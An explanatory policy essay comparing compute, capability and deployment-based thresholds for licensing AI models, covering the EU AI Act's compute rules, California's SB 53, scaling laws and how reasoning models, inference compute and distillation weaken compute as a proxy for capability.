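# Should AI Model Licensing Thresholds Track Compute, Capability or Deployment Context?

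## What is a licensing threshold, and how can one be judged?

Under AI licensing, a developer needs a government's permission before it trains, uses or releases certain AI models. The licensing threshold is the rule that determines which models need permission. The law needs such a rule because requiring permission for every model would be unworkable. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that registering even a small share of the roughly 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, could overwhelm a regulator.

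Most lawmakers so far have chosen computation, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Critics would rather test what a model can do, regulate how people use it, or consider the size of the company behind it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity under more scrutiny. Such rules are common. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra supervision from the Federal Reserve, and firms with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some of federal labour law's record-keeping requirements.

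### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs the model over a huge body of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The model gains most of its general knowledge in one long run called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data. It usually takes far less computation than pre-training, around 1% as much according to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Distillation is training on the outputs of a stronger model, which passes on some of that model's skill.

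In this debate, compute means the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP.

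Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model gives so many answers that together they can use orders of magnitude more compute than training did.

Developers also choose how people reach a model. A closed model stays on computers the company controls, and customers send requests to it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and fine-tune. A developer can withdraw a closed model or cut off anyone who misuses it, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

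### Which models, and what then?

People who argue about thresholds often confuse the question of which models a law covers with the question of what it requires of them. Toner and Fist, who wrote up a series of workshops on frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day), kept the two separate, asking first for a workable definition and then for a list of requirements. The separation matters because an objection to one is often really an objection to the other. A startup that protests against a 10^25 FLOP threshold may be willing to accept it if crossing it means filing a two-page form rather than applying for a licence that might take months.

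California's two attempts to regulate AI models differed more in the duties they set out than in how they chose which models to cover. Governor Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. Both used training compute to identify models. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements for pre-training safety procedures, yearly outside audits and full shutdown capability, among other things. By contrast, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, found broad agreement across jurisdictions on duties such as incident reporting, but disagreement about which models and companies should bear them.

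The lightest requirement is notification. The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has crossed, or will cross, its compute threshold. Registration requires the developer to file specified information and keep it current, and bars it from selling or running the model without an entry. Toner and Fist suggest an entry that includes the training compute, key facts about the data and architecture, test results and security practices. Even these light requirements need enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a study of US clinical trials, whose sponsors must record results in a federal database. Almost 55% of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules.

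Testing duties go further, since the developer must spend money finding out what its model can do, such as whether it can break into computer systems, and hand over the results. A licence goes furthest, because it makes the activity illegal unless an official reviews and approves an application. The US Food and Drug Administration licenses vaccines this way: the maker submits its laboratory and clinical studies and waits for approval. None of the American state laws on frontier models comes close to licensing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those of California, New York and Illinois as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

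The terms a law uses are a poor guide to which of these demands it contains. American pesticide "registration" involves a detailed cost-benefit review before the Environmental Protection Agency approves a product, so Guha and colleagues treat it as effectively a licence. The US executive order of June 2026 created a formally voluntary framework for AI models, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system.

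Heim and Koessler argue that a crude method of selecting models should trigger only low-cost, less definitive duties, and that the stricter the duty, the higher the threshold should be. A threshold can therefore be good enough to decide which developers must file a form but far too crude to decide which ones need a licence.

### When a threshold acts

The earliest a trigger can apply is before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that large training runs undergo a risk assessment before they start. Developers would receive authorisation for potentially risky runs only if they submit to oversight.

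The next stage is internal use, when a company's staff work with a model before its public release. A rule that applied only from release would miss theft of the weights from the company's servers during this stage, and anything the model does while staff experiment with it. SB 53 does cover internal use. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) reports that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a frontier model, as well as deploying it.

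Release is the most familiar point at which to require a licence, and for an open-weight model it is also the last point at which the developer has any control. Guha and colleagues describe a proposal from OpenAI researchers to require a licence for deploying a model widely, by analogy with drug regulation. After release, a law can still regulate how a model is used. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of AI systems in sensitive areas such as law enforcement, based on the task a system performs rather than the model behind it.

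A developer can estimate training compute when budgeting for a run, but it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists or count its users until after release. So regulators can't use a capability threshold to decide whether a training run may start unless they rely on a forecast instead of test results.

### Why laws use proxies, and how proxies fail

Legislatures care about risk, but nobody can measure it directly. It depends on a model's abilities, how many people want to misuse them, and how well society can absorb the damage. Guha and colleagues noted in 2024 that machine learning research had no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. So laws use proxies, which are things people can count that tend to rise and fall with the risk.

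Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. Because these links are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, though they defend its use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as a proxy too, but a closer one.

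A proxy can fail in two ways, and *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) defines both. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating for the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. One rule can be both. For example, a law covering every machine that achieves its goals would include a harmless program that plays board games but exempt a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal.

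Raising a numerical threshold exempts a larger number of dangerous models, and lowering it covers a larger number of harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a better proxy for danger. How serious each error is depends on what the law requires. A university laboratory that is wrongly covered loses an afternoon if it only has to fill in a registration form, but its project may end if it needs a licence.

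### Six tests for a threshold

Heim and Koessler defend compute by listing its useful features, and Bommasani and colleagues add other considerations. Together, these yield six tests that apply to any kind of threshold.

1. It tracks risk. Models above the line should be more dangerous than models below it, with respect to the harm the law is about. Bommasani and colleagues make this their starting point. A law against misuse should look at tests of the abilities in question, and a law meant to spare startups can reasonably look at revenue. It follows that no single number will suit every law.

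2. The answer comes early. A developer that expects to be covered can prepare, for example by tightening security during training so that nobody steals the weights. Rules on training data are of little use to a company that learns after deployment that it should have followed them.

3. Regulators and developers can measure it, and get the same figure. Without agreement on method, implementation stalls. Even compute has no settled standard: the EU counts the computation that goes into fine-tuning and into generating synthetic training data, whereas Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone.

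4. Outsiders can check it. If a company alone decides whether a law applies to it, many companies will decide that it does not, which is what Bommasani and colleagues say happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. That helps less when the developer owns the data centre.

5. Evasion costs something. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. Toner and Fist give the example of bank customers who split up transactions because banks must report those above $10,000. A developer could similarly tune a model to fail a test while keeping the ability. Cutting training compute is harder to fake, since with the same methods less compute gives a weaker model. (And sometimes staying under the line is what the regulator wanted.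 Guha and colleagues point out that someone has to tell the two situations apart.)

6. Someone can update it. Bommasani and colleagues want a way to replace the metric itself as well as the number.

Another advantage of compute, according to Heim and Koessler, is that it rises with the developer's budget, so a compute threshold spares small actors. This concerns who should carry the burden, which is a separate question from whether the threshold finds dangerous models. Heim and Koessler also expect the tests to conflict, because the quantities closest to risk are usually the hardest to measure.

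### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort candidate thresholds by whether they describe the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself, or its effect on the world. They find a precedent outside AI for each category.

| Kind | Example for AI | Precedent | View of Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer staff skip certain workplace-injury logs | Generally undesirable |
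| Cost | Training compute | US clean-air permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Never alone; at most a first filter |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may lack the data, especially for open models |

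Their case against developer-level thresholds is mostly about head count. A head-count threshold could miss a company like China's DeepSeek, which built influential models with a small staff, and would cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI. A revenue threshold could also cover such a firm, yet SB 53 uses one. The law combines a 10^26 FLOP threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits this combination with keeping the law's scope clear. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up a year after SB 53 passed, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California must make in implementing the law.

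### Four models to classify

Definitions only go so far, and four invented models make the disagreements easier to see.

Model A is a closed general-purpose model. Its developer, a company with billions of dollars in revenue, used 3×10^26 FLOP to train it. Most proposals for frontier regulation are meant to cover models like this, so a rule that excludes it needs a good justification.

Model B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. Training it took 8×10^24 FLOP, nearly forty times less than Model A. Its developer trained it partly on a stronger model's outputs, and it is nearly as good at hacking as the best models of a year ago.

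Model C belongs to a 20-person firm, which fine-tuned B with 10^22 FLOP and uses the result to screen job applicants. Fine-tuning took about an eight-hundredth of the compute used for B, so C's total is either 10^22 FLOP or slightly more than B's, depending on whether the law includes the compute used for B. C presumably inherited much of B's hacking skill. But the people it is most likely to hurt are applicants whom it rejects unfairly, and training compute doesn't measure that risk.

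Model D is a university's protein-design model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. It only designs proteins and cannot hold a conversation or write code. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biology tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and that data quality matters much more to what they can do, so the two are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for these tools. Toner and Fist think such advanced narrow models could pose serious risks, and doubt that one regulatory structure can handle both these and large general models.

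## How does a training-compute threshold work?

To apply a compute threshold, someone has to calculate a figure like Model A's 3×10^26 FLOP, and the law has to specify which computation counts toward it. The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which explain how the Commission intends to apply the EU's AI Act and include formulas. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

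### Two ways to do the sum

One method starts from the model and its training data. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and run them through the model. In the forward pass the computer works out the model's prediction, which takes about two operations for each parameter (another name for a weight): one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass it works out how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. So, roughly,

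C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula suits large "dense" language models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should include only the parameters in use.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach on average. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so U is well below 100%. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

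Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (1.2×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) gives 1.08×10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer could also estimate the total from hardware use. If the run occupied 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds, and each chip had the Commission's peak figure of 989 trillion operations per second, the total at 50% utilisation would be about 1.07×10^25, close to the first estimate. But utilisation is uncertain, and if the developer puts it at 45%, the total for the same run is 9.6×10^24, below the threshold.

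The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, as long as the developer documents its assumptions. A company that honestly reports 8×10^24 could have used as much as 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the exact method was not critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a frontier company whose model is thirty times over the threshold, but less so for a mid-sized developer whose largest run ends up near 10^25, because a debatable choice of U then decides whether it has to evaluate its model and report to the Commission.

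### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The Act has two tiers of general-purpose models, and the Commission uses compute to help identify both.

The lower tier covers any model that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission decided that nobody could write a precise list of those tasks. Instead it set an indicative criterion: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The number comes from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters as general enough if they learned from a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the compute behind eight widely used models of about that size and got figures from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23. (It had proposed a different number during consultation, then dropped academic research models from its sample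 as unrepresentative.)

A model's actual abilities override the criterion. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion, but it isn't a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe speech. A smaller model that turns out to be unusually versatile counts as general-purpose even if it doesn't meet the criterion.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act defines the upper tier, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, and the developer bears the burden of proving otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or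 impact are equivalent.

Developers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, since the developer has to reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate passes 10^25, the two-week notification period starts. If it doesn't, the developer must monitor its compute use throughout the model's development. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the developer reached it.

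The compute threshold fits the test awkwardly because the test changes over time and the threshold doesn't adjust with it. The Commission interprets "most advanced models" as a changing group and says that the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed, but the threshold used as a proxy for that level stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it.

### What goes into the total

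The Act counts "cumulative" computation, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, while Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning added little compute, at most 14% with one exception. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to keep re-measuring. But Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

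The European Commission chose the broad count, under which developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Three kinds of compute have caused most of the difficulty.

Synthetic data is training material that another model generated. If the data is private, the compute used to generate it counts, including compute for examples the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed them to find the ten. If the data is public, the compute used to generate it doesn't count, since developers may be unable to tell the data from other public text.

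The compute used to generate synthetic training data can add significantly to a model's total. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so a model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2×10^12 operations per token. Generating a trillion tokens would take about 2×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. However, the compute that trained the stronger model does not count towards the total of a model distilled from it. Counting it would put nearly every small model distilled from a frontier model over the threshold, including weak ones. Leaving it out means that a model can get much of its skill from a training run of 10^26 FLOP without any of that compute counting towards its own total.

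Compute from failed runs mostly doesn't count toward the threshold. Compute is excluded if it improved the model only through lessons that people learned, as with exploratory research or synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discarded. Compute for safety testing, or for training the auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning, is also excluded. The Commission doesn't explicitly mention abandoned pre-training runs, but its principles seem to imply that their compute counts if the developer starts the next run from the saved weights, and doesn't count if the developer deletes the weights and starts again, since only the lessons carry over.

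Continual learning makes compute harder to count, because developers often keep training a model after its release. The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, and counts everything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. A developer that releases a model at 9×10^24 FLOP and then uses a little over 10^24 on updates has therefore crossed the threshold, even if it wouldn't call the result a new model. A developer could dispute this, because the Act's preamble describes the activities that count as those meant to enhance the model "prior to deployment", and no court has yet had to decide the question.

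### When somebody else modifies the model

Companies often fine-tune models that other companies made. If the Act treated all of them as "providers" (the parties legally responsible for a model), thousands of small firms would have to complete the paperwork required of a model developer. But if it exempted them all, a company could transform a model completely without taking on any of a provider's obligations.

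Under the Commission's compromise, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The threshold is a ratio because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a model with more parameters. A fixed figure would therefore treat the same modification differently on a small model and a large one.

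If the modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3×10^22 if it isn't. For an original that took 8×10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows the figure can use about eighty times as much compute as one that doesn't.

Anyone who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it only has to document their changes and the data they added. The new provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

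The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold, and calls the rule forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most fine-tuning stays free of the duties. The objection is that the compute used for a modification is a poor guide to its effect. If post-training work can improve a model as much as several times its original training compute would, as the estimates in Heim and Koessler suggest, some modifications that use little compute will change a model far more than the Commission assumes. A third is also more than twice the 14% that Heim and Koessler gave as the largest share for fine-tuning, leaving aside one small robotics model. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of training budgets, which may bring more modifiers over the threshold.

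### The American threshold

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a US threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Companies training or planning to train models above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

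The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 uses the same number. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so California's count is closer to Europe's than to the one Heim and Koessler recommended. However, SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data and has nothing like the Commission's list of exclusions.

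New York also chose 10^26. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 went further by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law.

The EU and California thresholds differ in legal effect as well as by a factor of ten. Under SB 53, whether a model is covered depends only on whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, though some duties apply only to companies with high revenue. California can't designate a smaller model, as the EU can, and a developer above the threshold can't get an exemption by arguing that its model is harmless. California's approach is more predictable, but the choice of number matters more because nobody can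 correct a bad result in a particular case.

### The case for compute as a first filter

In the best-known defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue largely by elimination. They reason that a first filter must use something regulators can measure cheaply and early, which rules out risk estimates, capability tests and user numbers and leaves training compute.

In their scheme, the filter lets regulators see which models might be dangerous and makes companies spend enough on testing whether they are. The safeguards a model needs should then depend mostly on the test results. They would let a regulator require some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop any that prove unnecessary. They think most AI regulation should have nothing to do with compute.

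Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in autumn 2024 shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argued that compute thresholds protect startups. If regulators measured danger directly instead, every new model would need expensive tests. Thousands of these tests would be run on models that obviously couldn't help anyone build a bioweapon, and small companies would struggle to pay for them. The article proposed a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount people then expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it, and the government would raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. The article conceded that compute was the wrong tool for problems such as racial bias.

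I think the startup argument is the stronger of the two, but it has a condition attached.

The compute threshold has to keep rising as ordinary developers' training runs reach it, or it will burden the firms it was meant to exempt.

Supporters now make a narrower claim. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, advise against using compute to track a particular level of capability over time, because better methods keep making it possible to reach each level with less compute. They would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also moved towards a broader count, which by default includes all computation that directly updates the weights, with specific exceptions. They still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment,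 but they concede that pre-training compute predicts capability less well than it used to, and say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

### A fixed line and growing training runs

If the aim is to find the top 10 or 20 models, a fixed compute threshold gets worse at it every year because more models pass it. Epoch AI, a research group, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), who cite that count in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148).

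They first project the world's total compute for AI. Epoch's historical data suggest growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate forecast suggests 3.4 times. They give the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1. They then assume that 40% of this compute trains publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after, and that the largest single run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Finally, they divide the rest among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and draw models at random until the compute runs out.

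That pattern explains why the count speeds up. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of training compute, and models in the next tenfold band down used about 9%. The smaller models got a tenth of the compute but were a tenth of the size, so each band held roughly the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year in the top band. A threshold one band below the frontier therefore catches about 15 a year, and a threshold two bands below catches about 30. Since the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a fixed line slips by about two-thirds of a band annually, and each year's intake is about ten models larger than the last. (This is a simplification of their model, but it lands close to their median.)

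The forecast may be too high because some of the models will never reach the European market, and developers may avoid releasing models there because of the rules. But it may also be too low, because the Epoch dataset includes only notable models and so misses many smaller ones, and because the forecast ignores companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model. It also relies on assumptions about how compute is divided between training and other uses, in a period when developers have been changing how they use it.

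Whether 165 covered models would be too many depends on the purpose of the law. If a given amount of compute always produced the same danger, the hundredth model past 10^25 would deserve the same scrutiny as the first. Heim and Koessler list reasons to lower a threshold, because better methods get more capability from the same compute, and to raise it, because models above it may prove harmless or because poorer companies begin to cross it. The EU, however, chose to regulate the "most advanced" models, and most of those 165 would not meet its own definition.

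Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have less effect over time. In April 2025 it would have cut the number of models covered from about 30 to two, but by the end of 2028, on the median forecast, it would cut the number only by half. A threshold relative to the largest run, such as a tenth of its compute, would keep covering 14 to 16 models a year, about the number Erben and colleagues want. But whether a developer is in scope could then depend on a rival's training run, and companies often keep the size of those runs secret.

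The Commission can change the number by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, but it hasn't been quick to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, a review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), while the criteria for designating systemic-risk models had become a lower priority.

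By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes delayed duties for high-risk systems and simpler paperwork for smaller firms, but no change to the compute threshold. The threshold appears to have still been 10^25 in December 2026, four months after the Commission gained the power to fine companies for ignoring it.

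### Where the four models fall

| Model | EU, under the 2025 guidelines | California's SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed, 3×10^26 FLOP | Systemic-risk model | Frontier model | Covered |
| B: open-weight, 8×10^24 FLOP | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| C: B plus 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning | Firm does not become a provider | Not covered | Not covered |
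| D: protein design, 10^24 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | Not covered | Covered, if trained mainly on biological sequences |

Model A is easy. It is over every line, and a 30% error in the estimate would change nothing.

For Model C, the EU counts only the 20-person firm's own compute, 10^22 FLOP, which is far below the threshold of a third of B's total, about 2.7×10^24. Even if the firm didn't know B's training compute, it would fall below the substitute threshold of 3.3×10^22. Exempting the firm from these duties seems right, because documentation about training data would not help a job applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected.

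Model D shows how much the choice of category matters. The university trained it with ten times the compute in the EU's indicative criterion for general-purpose models, but D can't generate language, images or video, so the Commission would treat it like a weather model, not a general-purpose one. The presumption at 10^25 applies only to general-purpose models, so it wouldn't cover D even if the university had used a hundred times more compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold for models trained on biological data, which D could have exceeded by a factor of ten. The EU and California have no separate threshold for such models.

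Model B is hard to classify because its training compute is 20% below the EU threshold, well inside the margin of error. If its developer privately generated a trillion tokens of training data with a trillion-parameter model and didn't count that compute, the missing 2×10^24 FLOP would bring B right up to the threshold. If the developer bought the answers from another company instead, it would have to guess the size of that company's model to estimate the compute. The Commission could designate B anyway, but designation requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and B is about a year behind the best models at hacking. So B, which has serious hacking skills and can be downloaded by anyone, probably avoids the systemic-risk duties, while the developer of a mediocre chatbot trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission.

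## Does training compute still predict what a model can do?

A compute threshold makes sense only if models above it are generally more capable than models below it. The evidence for that comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by training many language models of different sizes and comparing the results. As a developer adds compute, with a sensible balance of parameters and data, the model's loss falls along a smooth curve:

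L = A × C^(−α)

Researchers model the effect of training compute as L = AC^(−α), where L is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to the results. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that halving L takes roughly 90 times more compute, which puts α at about 0.15. Ten times more compute therefore lowers L by about 30%.

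Additional training compute brings a poor but dependable return in capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that companies could forecast roughly what a training run would produce before paying for it, and that regulators could too. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, but underlying capability seems to rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

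The law describes what happens when a developer changes the compute and keeps the methods the same, but in practice the methods change every year. Caputo thought in early 2025 that pre-training might be reaching its limits, partly because good text was running out. Developers have kept scaling anyway. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year. But compute now explains less of the difference between models.

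### Hooker's critique and the o1 models

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. She called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) because, she argued, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's policy summary of the critique, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), lists ways to improve a model without a larger training run, such as removing duplicated text from the training data or letting the model use tools. It also cites a public leaderboard on which small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

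This comparison is weaker than it looks because BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, so the smaller model benefited from two more years of research. Parameters also aren't compute, since a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. The example is good evidence that a given amount of compute produces more capable models over time, but weak evidence about models developed at the same time. Cohere also complained that probably no existing model met the thresholds, but dozens had passed the European one within a year.

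The critics got a better example when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that many people had expected OpenAI's next model to use far more compute than GPT-4. OpenAI instead relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. The model learns to work through many intermediate steps before it replies.

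o1 was much better at maths and coding than earlier models. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version, which beat many frontier models in those subjects although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full o1 in maths and coding.

Later measurements support Ball and Ramakrishnan. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into one capability scale. o1-mini scores 2.16, slightly more than the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released five months later. GPT-5 scores 2.65, though it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ranking these three models by training compute would therefore put them in the wrong order of capability.

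Reinforcement learning uses compute too, and the EU and California both count it. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that training after the main run used to take about 1% of a developer's compute budget and that industry observers put it at 10 to 20% by mid-2025. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning can improve a model's maths and coding more than a FLOP of pre-training. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ a lot in what they can do, depending on how their developers divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

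### Compute that the total leaves out

Reasoning models also perform better when they run for longer on a problem, and neither law counts this inference compute. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that all the main compute thresholds exclude it.

The simplest way to use inference to increase capability is to have the model attempt the same problem many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) on each attempt. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). The user can test each attempt automatically and keep the one that works. Real gains are smaller because some problems are so hard for a given model that repetition barely helps. Fogelson and colleagues report that extra inference usually brings diminishing returns, and that returns diminish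 sharply when capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could use inference to match one trained with 10^26, but gives no measurement.

Inference also changes who controls a model's final capability. The developer chooses the training compute, but any user of an open-weight model can use more compute for inference. A regulator that looks only at the training run can't know how much compute users will add.

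The other large omission is distillation, in which a student model learns from solutions that a stronger model has already worked out, rather than having to discover them itself. The stronger model's training compute doesn't count towards the student's total, so each advance at the frontier gives smaller developers a better teacher without adding to the compute counted under the threshold.

### How fast is the cost of a capability falling?

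Researchers usually express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. If the factor is three, a developer needs a third as much training compute as the year before to reach the same performance.

In 2024, threefold a year became the standard estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. It came from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which Tadepalli (2026) includes in a review of such estimates, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The study found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 6-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

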